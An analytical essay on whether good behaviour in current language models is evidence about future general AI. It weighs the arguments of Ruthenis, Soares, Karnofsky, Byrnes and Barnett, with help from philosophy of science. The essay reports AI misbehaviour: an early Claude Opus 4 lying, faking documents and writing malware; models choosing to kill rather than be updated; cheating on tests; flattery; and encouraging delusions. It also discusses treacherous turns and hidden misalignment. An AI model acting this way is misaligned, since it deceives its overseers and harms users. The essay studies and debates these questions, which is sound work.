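Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, had already tried to give a specific reason in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023). Ruthenis argues that the fear of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, was based on humans, not language models. Humans can plot in secret, get better at plotting as they get more intelligent, and fight bitterly over small differences in values. On this argument, an AI that did all this better than humans would be dangerous.

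Some researchers had studied language models, found no sign of a hidden planner, and concluded that the fear of scheming AI was mistaken. Ruthenis accepts their findings but concludes that language models are not on the way to general intelligence. He thinks the same missing ability makes them both safe and limited. On his view, developers could make them a thousand times larger with the same kind of training without creating an AI that schemes, but the larger models would never invent whole new scientific fields on their own. The prediction about science has held up poorly, since systems built on language models now prove major open theorems, although their training has also changed since 2023.

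The danger arises because AI companies want the ability that current models lack. Ruthenis imagines a researcher who correctly concludes that current models are safe. The researcher later finds a small design change that removes one of the models' limitations, without noticing that the conclusion about safety depended on that limitation. The new system has hidden goals, and nobody is looking for them. On this account, removing the limit on ability also removes the limit on danger, so a good safety record among limited systems would not show that the new system is safe.

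In the main reply, a commenter whom Ruthenis calls Ryan argued that an AI no smarter than a person could still transform research if it were cheap and worked a hundred times faster, so evidence about systems not far beyond today's is valuable. Ryan also thought that language models might automate research while doing all their complicated planning in written steps that people could read. He gave this about a 15% chance, and another commenter thought the chance was much higher. In such systems, overcoming the limit on ability would not also remove the limit on secret plotting.

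Ryan called the phrase "nearly no data" "pretty overstated", because researchers could learn a lot from careful experiments on current models, including ones they had deliberately made misaligned. Ryan would have accepted the narrower claim that the good behavior of ordinary chatbots isn't much evidence about more powerful systems. Ruthenis conceded that the wish for a provocative title may have outweighed accuracy, and argued instead that the computations inside current models may leave out something essential to general intelligence, so people have little reason to assume that general intelligence will have the same limits. Ryan found that reasonable. Only step 3 of the unsampled-mechanism objection, the demand for a reason to think that results transfer, remained after the exchange, and it is much more modest than the title.

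A second critic objected to dividing AIs into those that are general and those that are not. The critic imagined that people feared an alien invasion and scientists caught an animal from the aliens' planet, as smart as a chimpanzee. If the scientists got it to summarize novels and follow instructions without any hidden motive, the critic thought this would be real, if partial, good news. Ruthenis compared this reasoning to that of a tribe that adopts a puppy from a nearby city and concludes from its affection that the city's rulers mean no harm. The critic answered that language models, unlike puppies, already do impressive intellectual work and remain easy to steer.

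This critic also estimated that current models favored the view that AI can greatly speed up science without dangerous goals, by a likelihood ratio of between 1.5 and 2. Someone who gave the opposite view a 30% chance would lower it to between 18% and 22%. That is a meaningful change, but the remaining chance is far from reassuring. The critic asked when Ruthenis would start to count such evidence if not now, and suggested giving each new system more weight the closer it comes to general intelligence.

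In a third exchange, Ruthenis wrote that nobody would study handwritten-digit recognition programs from around 2010 to learn what computations a language model performs. A commenter replied that people did study such programs, hoping that similar methods would go much further, and that they were right. Ruthenis agreed that the older work taught people how training behaves, but said it did not reveal which computations a later model would learn. If that is correct, a sweep might tell us a lot about how a training method behaves and very little about a mind shaped by some other process.

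### What philosophers would say about a mechanism with no name

The troll with the electrons is a version of a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Goodman picked a future date and called a thing "grue" if it is examined before that date and is green, or is not examined before that date and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same record supports both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". The two claims disagree about emeralds not examined before that date, and we can't tell from their logical form which one to believe.

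Goodman's answer was that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in far more predictions. "Accepts shutdown" and "accepts shutdown until some unnamed mechanism arrives, and then refuses" both fit every good sweep so far. The second looks a lot like "grue", so Goodman would favor the first. But people have been predicting the behavior of AI models in such terms for only a few years, so "accepts shutdown" isn't nearly as well entrenched as "green".

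A less famous example in Goodman's book is more useful here. Suppose someone opens many bags of marbles and finds that each contains marbles of only one color. A single red marble from a new bag is then good evidence that the rest of that bag is red, because all the other bags were uniform in color. Past changes of mechanism in AI could serve as the other bags. If alignment results from before each change had usually held up after it, that would be a reason to expect today's results to hold up after the next change. If they had usually failed, proponents of the claim could expect another failure without naming the next mechanism.

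John Norton thinks that whether past evidence carries over depends on facts about the particular subject, and that no general rule can settle it. He calls this the material theory of induction. If a few samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, we can conclude that all samples do, because samples of the same element generally share their physical properties. If a few samples of wax melt at 91°C, we can't conclude the same about all wax, because "wax" is a name for many different mixtures. Ruthenis's complaint is in effect that "AI" is a word like "wax", covering both language models and whatever comes after them.

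Norton's view creates a problem for both sides. A flat line in a sweep can't support a conclusion about a new mechanism until somebody knows a fact that connects the two, and nobody can know such a fact about a mechanism they can't describe. The argument from humans to dangerous AI also needs a connecting fact. One of Ruthenis's critics made this point without mentioning Norton. The critic noted that humans mostly don't destroy the world and mostly care about other people, so one could also generalize from them to a comforting conclusion about AI. To choose between the two generalizations, the critic wanted to know what causes the dangerous behavior in humans and whether the same cause would operate in AI.

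The philosopher Kyle Stanford is more sympathetic to unnamed possibilities. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), he argues that scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory because it beat every rival they could think of, only for later scientists to replace it with one that nobody had thought of at the time. His main examples are nineteenth-century theories of heredity, such as Charles Darwin's proposal that every part of the body sheds tiny particles that collect in the reproductive cells. Stanford concludes that scientists in fields with this kind of history should expect that they are missing serious alternatives now. Similarly, a laboratory that had checked alignment under every known mechanism would not have ruled out dangers that nobody there had thought of.

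This is the best philosophical support for the unsampled-mechanism objection because it gives a reason to take unnamed mechanisms seriously, though it doesn't show that they are dangerous. Stanford's history is also a reason to doubt the proponents' own theory about how abilities and goals spread as minds improve. A mechanism that nobody has thought of might preserve alignment or make it easier to achieve, so an unnamed mechanism can at most weaken the sweep as evidence. In the earlier example, someone who gave the sharp left turn a 30% chance could use such a mechanism to justify staying at 30% after a good sweep, but not going up to 60%.

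### Four tests for a fair appeal

To judge a claim that past evidence won't carry over, we can ask four questions about the person making it:

1. Do they have evidence for the mechanism, apart from its usefulness in explaining away the record?
2. Have they said what will break, and under what conditions?
3. Did they say so before the contrary evidence arrived?
4. Do they treat alarming records in the same way as reassuring ones?

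The second question can be answered without giving a date. An engineer can know what load will break a bridge without knowing when a truck that heavy will cross it. The third question matters for the reason Lakatos gave, and critics object most strongly on this point, saying that the worry explains everything after the fact. The fourth applies to critics as much as to proponents. A claim that fails the tests may still be true, but the appeal to a new mechanism then gives us no reason to believe it.

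The case against Bankman does well. Frauds of this type are common, steady returns of 20% are rare, and an auditor could look for the missing investments. The Epistemologist can't say what year the fund will collapse, but can say that it will happen when investors try to withdraw more than new investors bring in. The warning also comes while the fund is still paying. The dialogue has no alarming evidence about the fund's record that could test even-handedness, but it has some about AI. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, threatened people. Yudkowsky mocks people who count chatbots' polite behavior but leave out the threats. He doesn't rely on the threats himself, since he thinks such talk comes at a stage when it reflects no deep drive.

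Ruthenis's argument has a more mixed record on the same tests. There is independent evidence that companies want abilities that current models lack, and so will look for new mechanisms. But the claim that these abilities bring scheming with them rests almost entirely on humans, a single, disputed example. On the second test, Ruthenis is clearer than Soares, because Ruthenis claims that the limit on ability is also the limit on danger. An AI that invented new scientific fields on its own and had no hidden goals would refute the argument. However, it would be hard to confirm that the AI had no hidden goals, and a defender could always say that the fields were not new enough. To pass the test properly, Ruthenis would have to say in advance which discoveries count.

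Ruthenis was responding to reassuring studies that already existed, so the argument is an after-the-fact explanation of those studies. But it is a real prediction about the mechanisms that companies have added since December 2023, because it came before any results from them.

Ruthenis does unusually well on one part of the last test. If language models are poor evidence about general AI, then their misbehavior is poor evidence too. Ruthenis accepts this, and even says that language models of any size would not cause human extinction. Many people who dismiss good results from current models still cite the bad ones. But Ruthenis is less even-handed with evidence from humans, citing their scheming and wars while leaving out most of their cooperation.

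## What do proponents say would change their minds?

Soares answered the charge of unfalsifiability three years before Barnett and colleagues put it in the title of their essay. In a footnote to the post that introduced the sharp left turn, he has an imaginary reader ask whether he will keep believing that alignment is hard even as evidence arrives that it is easy.

### Soares's footnote

Soares first sets aside language models' skill at answering moral questions, because he thinks learning quickly what people want is a different trait from adopting it as an aim. Another footnote illustrates this with animals. Chimpanzees follow human cues better than squirrels do, but Soares sees no particular reason to think that, if both were made clever enough to understand that evolution had shaped them to reproduce, chimpanzees would be more likely than squirrels to give up their hunger and eat only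 to have more offspring.

This is a good reason to discount a model's answers to moral questions. Soares extends the point to alignment scores in general, which is harder to justify because some tests record what a model does when it has tools and a task to finish. That behavior is closer to his concern than the model's answers about ethics are.

He also admits that, if he is right, people have already seen most of the evidence that could warn them, so those who doubt the danger now will probably go on doubting it until it is too late. He doesn't list this evidence, but the post relies most on the evolution of humans, which critics know about and find unconvincing. If little more evidence is coming, the two sides will have to settle the argument by agreeing on how much weight the existing evidence deserves.

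Soares says a technical understanding of intelligence could undermine his model. AI passing certain capability thresholds without a turn could also persuade him, although he can't say which ones and calls them "hopefully-I'll-know-it-when-I-see-it" thresholds. A full superintelligence without a turn would convince him, but too late to matter. Similarly, in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* (2023), he says developers can teach a model to avoid a behavior by penalizing examples of it, but can't do this for destroying the world, because the first example already comes too late.

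If proponents don't name a threshold, nobody can tell when AI has passed it. AI systems have proved major open conjectures in mathematics since 2022, and none has taken a turn like the one Soares describes. He could fairly reply that he was writing about mastering fields like physics, bioengineering and psychology, and that mathematics is a special case because a computer can check every step of a proof. But critics would then need to know which achievements in those fields would count as passing the threshold without threatening the world.

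A technical understanding of intelligence sounds more like a scientific result, but Soares doesn't say what it would have to show. It might show, for example, that an AI can become generally competent without any pressure to drop the aims it had in training. In an online discussion of his views, a participant who shared some of his pessimism was more concrete, saying that a good theoretical argument that a certain training method makes an AI care about its users would be persuasive. The participant had in mind something like the argument that animals will usually care about their offspring's survival, because otherwise their genes would spread less. A critic was surprised that such a loose argument would be enough, and thought that developers select for what they want more directly than evolution does. The participant replied that an AI can change the selection pressure acting on it.

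Soares does not expect this kind of understanding to arrive in time. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), he writes that he no longer thinks people can finish the alignment work before the capabilities arrive, unless they achieve some uncharacteristically impressive theoretical triumph. He also expects interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to reveal flaws in an AI's design before it reveals where its goals are wrong. So he thinks he probably won't get one of the two observations that could change his mind in time.

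### The question about in-context learning

In the comments on Soares's follow-up post, someone asked what would change his mind about whether good behavior would survive the turn, or whether the turn would happen at all. The commenter asked whether finding smooth scaling laws for in-context learning would do so. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a new task from the text in front of it, without any change to its parameters. Scaling laws for it would be formulas that predict how this ability grows as models get larger.

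The reply only quoted the story of the fictional company OpenMind and the footnote, and did not address in-context learning. The question deserved a direct answer, because in-context learning already happens without gradient descent, and the follow-up post predicts that many of the dangerous gains will come from such learning.

A smooth law would be evidence against a sudden jump by this route, since developers could forecast how well the next model would learn from its context. But Krakovna and colleagues treated suddenness as an optional part of the argument, and an AI whose ability rose smoothly could still pass the point where it had reason to resist correction. The law also wouldn't cover a system with lasting memory. Soares could reasonably have answered that such a law would shift his view slightly.

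### A test that Soares partly accepted

The most detailed attempt to get specifics from Soares is Holden Karnofsky's *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023). Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote it after a long exchange of messages with Soares, who reviewed the text. It covers one part of Soares's case. He thinks an AI able to do original research has to acquire habits that help with almost any goal, such as gaining resources, keeping options open and removing obstacles, and that it would acquire them well before it learned to avoid obviously dangerous actions in unfamiliar situations. He was about 85% confident of this, while Karnofsky thought it possible but much less likely.

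Soares and Karnofsky discussed an imaginary AI, about a thousand times larger than GPT-3, whose developers give it a little extra training to imitate an alignment researcher called Alice. At first it can predict her next step from simple patterns, such as her habit of studying one artificial neuron after another. When she finishes the neurons, she has to rethink her whole approach. Soares thinks the AI can follow her then only if it has acquired the same general habits of pursuing goals, and that otherwise it would wander, perhaps by studying the first neuron again. Karnofsky thinks an AI could do excellent alignment research while remaining dumb in many ways and reflecting little on its own goals.

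This disagreement leads to different predictions. Karnofsky proposed that Soares should change his mind if an AI became the top contributor to a good alignment paper without doing anything dangerous. The AI would have to come from training methods not too different from those of 2023 and still be silly in important ways. The paper would have to reach at least the 20th percentile of quality among a list of existing papers and posts that Karnofsky named. He said he would move towards Soares's view if AIs became lead authors of papers as interesting as the average one in *Science* or *Nature* but produced nothing comparable on alignment.

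Soares was less optimistic about getting a clear signal, because many people have had high hopes for alignment work that he considers obviously hopeless. But he could imagine clear signals of roughly this kind and thought it was good to state them explicitly.

Someone confident in a view should expect a signal against it to be possible but unlikely, so saying this need not be evasive. To use invented numbers, the signal might have a 5% chance of appearing if Soares is right about research and a 40% chance if he is wrong.

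| | Someone who starts at 85% | Someone who starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance they give to seeing the signal | 10% | 33% |
| Their confidence if it appears | 41% | 3% |
| Their confidence if it does not | 90% | 28% |

Seeing the signal would more than halve the first person's confidence, and not seeing it would make the second person more worried. Both therefore hold views that evidence could count against, as Popper wanted. AI systems now do a growing share of the research at leading laboratories, so the test is much closer to practical use than it was in 2023.

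The hard part is agreeing on whether the signal has appeared. Karnofsky pointed out that if he found an AI's papers impressive and Soares did not, each would think events supported his own view. They could make this less likely by having Soares grade a mix of AI and human papers without knowing which were which. Even a good result would leave half of the disagreement open. Karnofsky could not find a similar test of whether an AI would keep avoiding dangerous actions, because Soares expects trouble only in situations far from anything in training.

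Soares also said that his confidence comes from imagining a game. He proposes a way for the AI to go wrong, and an opponent answers with training data that would have corrected that fault. He then proposes a subtler fault, and so on. Soares wins if his opponent has to invent unlikely training data, and his opponent wins if Soares has to claim that the AI learned something unnatural. Soares expects to win, although he admits that the players would struggle to agree on whose claims were less plausible. One reader of the exchange suggested that skeptics play the game with Soares or Yudkowsky. By his own account, Soares should become less confident if an opponent kept winning with data that developers would plausibly use, and this could happen before anybody built the AI.

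### When Byrnes thinks the problem would not arise

Steven Byrnes uses "sharp left turn" to mean the transition to AIs that build up knowledge on their own. Replying to a comment on his review, he wrote that the sharp left turn problem would definitely disappear if AIs always had basically the same concepts, powers and ways of thinking as their human supervisors, and if people continually re-aligned them. He called this assumption dubious. Even if it held, other dangers would remain, such as a failure of coordination among the people who build AI.

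The conditions would work because, as Byrnes sees it, the problem comes from options that nobody foresaw. An AI might be obedient while it has only the options its developers had in mind, and then discover technologies and ideas that lead the same motives to quite different goals. If its supervisors understood each discovery as the AI made it, they could tell it what to do about the discovery. Byrnes thinks people now work with language models in roughly this way, supplying much of the judgment themselves, but he expects developers to build AIs that do not need the help.

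Byrnes does not say how to check the conditions, but for most of them a test is easy to imagine:

- To check whether an AI shares its supervisors' concepts, a laboratory could let it study a new field for ten weeks while experts read its notes. Each week the experts would predict its decisions in 100 new cases. If they got 95 right in the first week and 60 in the last, the AI would have acquired ideas that they did not share.
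- To compare powers, the laboratory could give the AI and its supervisors the same tasks and tools. This condition already fails in mathematics, where AI systems have proved conjectures that nobody else could. That doesn't mean a turn is coming, only that this particular reassurance is no longer available in that field.
- To check re-alignment, it could measure how many of the AI's decisions depend on lessons that no supervisor has reviewed.

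Checking re-alignment is the least straightforward of these. A commenter had proposed measuring the freedom, or "slack", that a system has between corrections. Byrnes replied by asking what that would mean for OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length, or for the game-playing program AlphaZero. The commenter compared learning methods that update after each step with methods that wait until the end of an episode, but was still looking for a precise definition.

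In his follow-up post, Soares makes a prediction about an AI's concepts, which researchers could test in a similar way. He expects tools for reading an AI's knowledge to fail at about the time its abilities begin to generalize far beyond training. He compares this to scientists who scan our ancestors' brains throughout evolution and learn to interpret the visual cortex, but whose tools suddenly become inadequate when humans invent abstract mathematics. A laboratory could run an interpretability tool on the same AI before and after it taught itself a new field. If the tool kept working through several such changes, part of his argument would look weaker.

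Good results on all of these tests would be reassuring only about the AIs tested, since Byrnes requires the conditions to hold at every step. One commenter argued that progress looks gradual, and that if each model is only 10% more capable than the last, methods that work on one should also work on the next. Byrnes replied that humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with basically the same brains they had 100,000 years ago. An AI that learned by itself could also improve without its developers enlarging it. He told the commenter that observing models that have not gone through the transition cannot settle what happens after it.

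Byrnes accepts that AI tools might make alignment researchers 50% more productive before the transition, but not that AIs could make them ten times as productive, or replace them, until after it. An AI that replaced alignment researchers while still unable to accumulate knowledge on its own would therefore prove him wrong. It might also count against Soares on Karnofsky's test.

### Statements since 2025

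The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds little detail to the 2022 footnote, at least where it discusses testing weak AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Resources for Introduction*, describe the supplement as answers to common questions about each chapter. It warns that lessons from weak AIs depend on an untested theory of how minds change, which implies that a well-tested theory would make those lessons more useful. Such a theory would be close to the technical understanding that Soares asked for three years earlier.

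A defender of the book who shares its pessimism wrote that this pessimism came from years of searching for solutions and finding none. They also thought a non-expert who became equally pessimistic from reading the book alone would be making a mistake. If failed searches are the evidence, then a solution that survived the proponents' criticism should reduce their pessimism. But the proponents would also judge whether it had survived, so this test has the same weakness as Karnofsky's.

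People outside Soares's institute have named clearer thresholds, although they do not necessarily accept his argument. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who thinks problems are particularly likely when AI systems go from less to more powerful than humans, because many more actions, including deception, then become possible. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expects much to break down once models are "qualitatively very superhuman". Amodei's threshold is more useful for a test because AI may cross it in one field at a time. Once an AI is far beyond humans in everything, it might be too late to learn from the result.

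### How the answers compare

An observation can separate the two sides only if they give it different probabilities, so critics' forecasts matter too. Quintin Pope (2023), in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, expects future advances in capability to resemble past ones and not to break existing alignment techniques completely. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* forecasts that AIs able to compete with humans might keep following instructions even with much broader powers than they had in training, because models already have the concept of following instructions before developers train them to do it.

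| Proponent | Observation that would count against the worry | Is it specific? | Could it come before the point of no return? | Would a critic expect something different? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | A technical understanding of intelligence that contradicts his model | No | Yes, but he doubts that it will | Partly; critics might expect such a theory to favor them, but not soon |
| Soares | AI passes certain thresholds without a turn | No | Yes | Yes; Pope expects alignment techniques to keep working |
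| Soares | Full superintelligence without a turn | Yes | No | Yes |
| Soares, on Karnofsky's proposal | AIs do original alignment research without dangerous behavior | Mostly, but the two may disagree about which papers count | Yes | Yes |
| Soares, in his follow-up post | Interpretability tools keep working while an AI masters new fields | Yes, once somebody chooses the tool and the fields | Yes | Probably, though some critics also expect the tools to need repair |
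| Byrnes | AIs keep human-like concepts and powers, and people continually re-align them | Partly; nobody has defined how much re-alignment is enough | Yes, but only for the AIs tested | Some would, because they expect people to stay closely involved |
| Byrnes | AIs replace alignment researchers before they can accumulate knowledge on their own | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The entries about alignment research are the best tests because they describe something that AI companies are already trying to achieve and that the two sides disagree about. Soares did not propose that test, and he agreed to it only with qualifications. To make it binding, he would have to say in advance which AI-produced research would count.

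Critics would also have to say what would change their minds. Soares had written an imaginary dialogue in which one researcher saw no reason to worry. The researcher replied that they were both worried and disagreed only about how confident Soares should be, and gave Soares's view a probability of perhaps 20%. Soares had also written that he could already see why the clever ideas he had considered would fail. The researcher answered that an unexpected idea is by definition one Soares has not considered yet. The researcher expected Soares to find this position unfalsifiable, but thought that made little practical difference because people should be searching harder for such ideas anyway.

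## What do critics say the worry got wrong?

The observations that Soares said would change his mind are all in the future, but critics complain more about what has already happened. They say AI models turned out to be useful and mostly obedient, yet people who had warned about AI for two decades saw little reason to revise their views. Barnett and colleagues make this complaint at length in their November 2025 essay. One reader found their arguments hard to trust because they founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all valuable work. Barnett replied that he had publicly criticized arguments for AI risk since at least 2023, before he planned to start a company.

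### The charge

Barnett and colleagues ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory that also makes predictions about existing AIs, not for an unfriendly superintelligence as proof. They call a theory that makes predictions only about superintelligence "functionally unfalsifiable". They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models, or that AI this capable would be easy to make friendly, yet called each new result compatible with what they had always believed.

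Critics who say the worry predicts nothing often add a complaint that conflicts with that charge. One said that Yudkowsky had expected a small group to write a self-improving AI, had mocked neural networks and had played down the importance of computing power. The same critic said that language models had made old thought experiments about machines granting wishes in disastrous ways obsolete, because the models basically do what people want. If this history is right, Yudkowsky did make predictions that could fail and some of them did, which is a reason to trust his other forecasts less but does not show that he predicted nothing.

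The essay's best-known argument compares a friendly AI to a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. Yudkowsky and Soares had written that an AI's friendly talk is weak evidence about what goes on inside it, since its developers trained it to talk that way, and that most goals that could lead an AI to play a friendly role would turn out badly if the AI pursued them hard. Barnett and colleagues answer that people could reason the same way about the coworker, who may be generous or may be planning to poison everyone, since many possible goals would lead to cookies. They argue that we rightly ignore the possibility of poisoning unless we have specific evidence of a plot.

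Suppose one coworker in a million is a poisoner, a poisoner would certainly bring cookies, and one in 20 of the others would. Somebody who brings cookies then has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of being a poisoner, which is higher than before. We still eat the cookies because poisoners are extremely rare, not because cookies are good evidence of kindness. Proponents of the worry do not think misaligned AI is rare, largely because they compare AI training with human evolution. Critics reject that comparison because training adjusts every parameter of a network, while evolution could act only through genes.

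The coworker also differs from an AI in that nobody trained them to bring cookies. If the company had dismissed everyone who came without cookies, bringing them would be weaker evidence of generosity. The example therefore doesn't answer the point about training, but it does answer the point about most possible goals, because counting possible goals is not very informative unless we know how likely each one is.

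### The six incidents

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer evidence about existing AIs. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a page of the online supplement to their book, they compare an AI that deeply wants to help with one whose strange drives happen to coincide with helpfulness under normal conditions. Both AIs would behave well under those conditions, so Yudkowsky and Soares look for differences in unusual situations. They list six cases that they think look just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts.

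| Case | What happened | What complicates it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, early version | It lied about its goals, faked legal documents, left itself secret notes and tried to write self-spreading malware | The testers' instructions invited such reasoning; Anthropic judged the final version roughly in line with other models |
| Ten models in an Anthropic test | Nine showed a willingness to kill a person rather than undergo an update | The scenario was hypothetical, and the models may have been acting out a part |
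| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | It cheated on coding tasks, and one user reported that it apologized and then cheated again | Anthropic described the cheating as occasional |
| Grok | It made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler" | Its instructions reportedly told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims |
| ChatGPT | It flattered users excessively after an update | Its training seems to have rewarded flattery |
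| Several chatbots | They encouraged delusions in some users, including some who became psychotic or suicidal | Some users may already have been vulnerable, and one bot had instructions to blur reality and fiction |

Barnett and colleagues think all six cases are distinctly human. For example, Hitler was a real person and an antisemite, so an antisemitic chatbot is not alien. They also point out that such behavior is rare, since most chatbots, like most people, are not wildly antisemitic. They conclude that the cases support a theory of human drives better than the theory they were meant to support.

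The critics are right that people lie, cheat, flatter and blackmail, and that language models learned from human writing. But a model can arrive at a human behavior in a way that a person wouldn't. In a point-by-point reply on the forum LessWrong, S.K. noted that an employee wrote Grok's instructions to steer it away from left-wing views, and that almost no ordinary person would respond to such instructions by playing a Nazi. The essay dismisses the strange behavior that AIs show when given inputs designed to break them, on the grounds that there is no reason to expect a superintelligence to face such inputs. That argument doesn't cover Grok, because its instructions weren't written to break it.

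S.K.'s other example is harder to describe as human behavior. OpenAI's GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals and told users to post messages about it on Reddit. Yudkowsky and Soares give similar examples outside their list of six, in which GPT-5 wrote terrible prose that other models admired and Claude 3.5 Sonnet walled Minecraft players into a small box to protect them. These cases are better evidence than the blackmail or the cheating that AIs are strange. They are also less alarming, since odd taste in prose does not make a model dangerous.

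In the delusion cases, chatbots encouraged delusions even though they called this harmful when asked about it in general terms. Yudkowsky and Soares treat this as early evidence that an AI can know what is good without doing it. Soares drew the same distinction when he discounted models' answers to moral questions. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody knows why the chatbots did this, and that a model may simply lose track of what it knows six hours into a conversation.

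S.K. cites an August 2025 investigation by Tim Hua, which found that the model Kimi K2 encouraged psychosis least often. Its developers had not trained it to flatter people. Critics can say this supports their view that developers get what they train for. But OpenAI did not want its users to become delusional, so proponents can reply that a company may train for something without realizing it. Both points seem correct, and together they suggest that the behavior came from a badly chosen reward, which developers can fix once they notice it.

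### What the incidents can confirm

Yudkowsky and Soares compare their theory with the theory that it is easy to make AIs nice, which they attribute to AI companies. Barnett and colleagues take a middle view, expecting human-like AIs that sometimes fail and that developers then correct. The table starts with equal confidence in all three views and assumes that a list of incidents like the six had a 90% chance of appearing if AIs have strange drives, 80% if they have human-like ones and 20% if it is easy to make AIs reliably nice.

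| View | Before | After a list like the six | After a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strange drives that mostly coincide with helpfulness | 33% | 47% | 9% |
| Human-like drives with occasional failures | 33% | 42% | 18% |
| Reliable niceness is easy | 33% | 11% | 73% |

With these invented numbers, the incidents are strong evidence against easy niceness but barely distinguish Yudkowsky and Soares's theory from their critics' views. If bad behavior confirms their theory, good behavior has to count against it, and a clean record would have counted heavily. Another critic used the same rule to argue that the worry must have been testable all along, since its proponents had grown more confident over the years, and complained that people sympathetic to the worry deny this.

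Yudkowsky and Soares can consistently treat good behavior in ordinary conversations as neutral, because they expect it from both kinds of AI. But they chose unusual situations as the test, so the one model in ten that did not choose to kill should count slightly in the critics' favor. So should Anthropic's finding that extreme actions were rare and hard to elicit in the final Claude Opus 4, though more common than in earlier models.

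Proponents may not count such improvements as evidence against their theory. S.K. quotes Yudkowsky as saying that companies may well get a handle on AI-induced psychosis, through patches that "push the weirdness further from view". That could be true, but if every repair counts as concealment, no success in unusual situations can weaken the theory, while failures there still support it.

Testing each new model in 500 unusual situations that its developers had never seen could show whether they had fixed a problem or only hidden it. If they had only hidden it, models should keep failing in the new situations at about the old rate. A fall in the failure rate from 8% to 1% over several generations would favor the critics, provided the models could not tell they were being tested, though S.K. thinks leading models probably can.

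Proponents also deserve less credit for predicting that models would cheat than it may seem. Yarrow Bouchard, commenting under a 2026 repost of the essay by Barnett and colleagues, pointed out that researchers had described such behavior before Yudkowsky began writing about friendly AI. In a 1998 paper, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle was rewarded for moving toward a goal but not penalized for moving away, so it rode in circles. Anyone who knew this work could have predicted that later AIs would exploit badly designed rewards, so the prediction was not risky by Popper's standard. Critics share the prediction, and Barnett and colleagues list reward hacking, the usual name for this behavior, among the most plausible future risks.

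### Would human-like AI be safe?

Several replies agree that the incidents look human but argue that this is not comforting. Tristan Katz, another commenter, doubted that the word "alien" matters, because a single human who became superintelligent would probably also cause a disaster by pursuing preferences that others do not share. S.K. added that if AIs have human drives, aligning them may be no easier than it would have been to prevent the Germans from embracing Nazism.

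Bouchard answered that an argument about human-like AI is no longer Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, which depends on AI having goals almost unrelated to ours. In Bouchard's view, the new argument needs its own defense, partly because humanity has long experience of containing ambitious people. This correction is fair, but it also limits what the essay achieved. Even if the essay refutes the claim about alien drives, it does not refute the sharp left turn, which requires only that alignment fail to keep up with ability.

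*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that the importance of the question depends on what kind of AI developers build. If an AI pursues long-term goals of its own as hard as it can, both alien goals and slightly flawed human goals are serious problems. If developers instead build AIs to follow instructions in safe ways, more error is tolerable, because the most important motivations are those that govern how the AI carries out instructions. On this view, the most worrying of the six incidents are those in which a model worked against the people instructing it, as Claude Opus 4 did, whether or not a human might have done the same.

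### Does the lack of plots count?

Barnett and colleagues also point out that millions of people use AIs every day, in situations that never appeared in training and often with new tools, and hardly anyone catches an AI plotting to kill everybody. They think the theory would most naturally predict such plots. S.K. replied that no existing model could take over or survive without people, so a model would gain nothing by trying. If that is right, proponents and critics should both expect few plots, and the lack of them is little evidence either way. The reply would be less persuasive about AIs that could survive on their own.

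A commenter called "nonn" objected to the demand for empirical evidence. They argued that if the dangerous behavior appears only in very capable systems, a sound argument that it will appear is reason for concern, even though no experiment can yet show it. Barnett and colleagues had allowed for theoretical arguments as long as the theory had some evidential support. The remaining disagreement is over whether the theory has that support, which a valid argument cannot provide if someone doubts one of its premises.

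Critics cite the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-5 as evidence that iteration works. Developers released models, saw what went wrong and corrected it, and the models became much easier to control. Yudkowsky and Soares think that this stops helping once an AI is strong enough to resist. Barnett and colleagues reply that there is a long middle range of power in which an AI, like Microsoft, would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world. AIs in that range would give people time to notice problems and correct them.

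S.K. answered with *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which a company improves its AI step by step. An intermediate version becomes misaligned, but nobody notices because people can no longer read its reasoning. The scenario shows how gradual progress could fail, but because it is fiction, it doesn't show that this is likely. It also suggests that finding out whether people can detect misalignment in intermediate versions would settle the dispute.

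### Barnett and Kokotajlo

Barnett had raised the same complaint before the essay, when GPT-4 was the standard example of a strong model. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, he examined whether Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger should now consider alignment easier than they once did, since GPT-4 seemed to follow directions and stay within moral limits fairly well. He stressed that he was not claiming they had thought AIs would fail to understand human values.

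In a later exchange about this with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, Barnett described a conversation he kept having. He would say that people around 2015 had expected it to be hard to build a general AI that follows human values, and that instruction-following models, which he considered weak general AIs, should change their minds. They would answer that they had only doubted whether an AI would care about human values, not whether it would understand them. Barnett thought this missed his point, because the models actually do what people ask.

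Kokotajlo gave a different answer. He had always expected AIs to do what people ask while the AIs were too weak to seize power, and he cited a passage from *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In Bostrom's story, self-driving vehicles and military robots cause accidents, but smarter ones cause fewer, and people conclude that smarter AIs are safer. Researchers then test a more general AI in a closed environment, where it behaves better as they make it more intelligent. The few people still warning of danger have a history of false alarms. Then comes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI that cooperated more and more while it was weak strikes without warning once it is strong enough.

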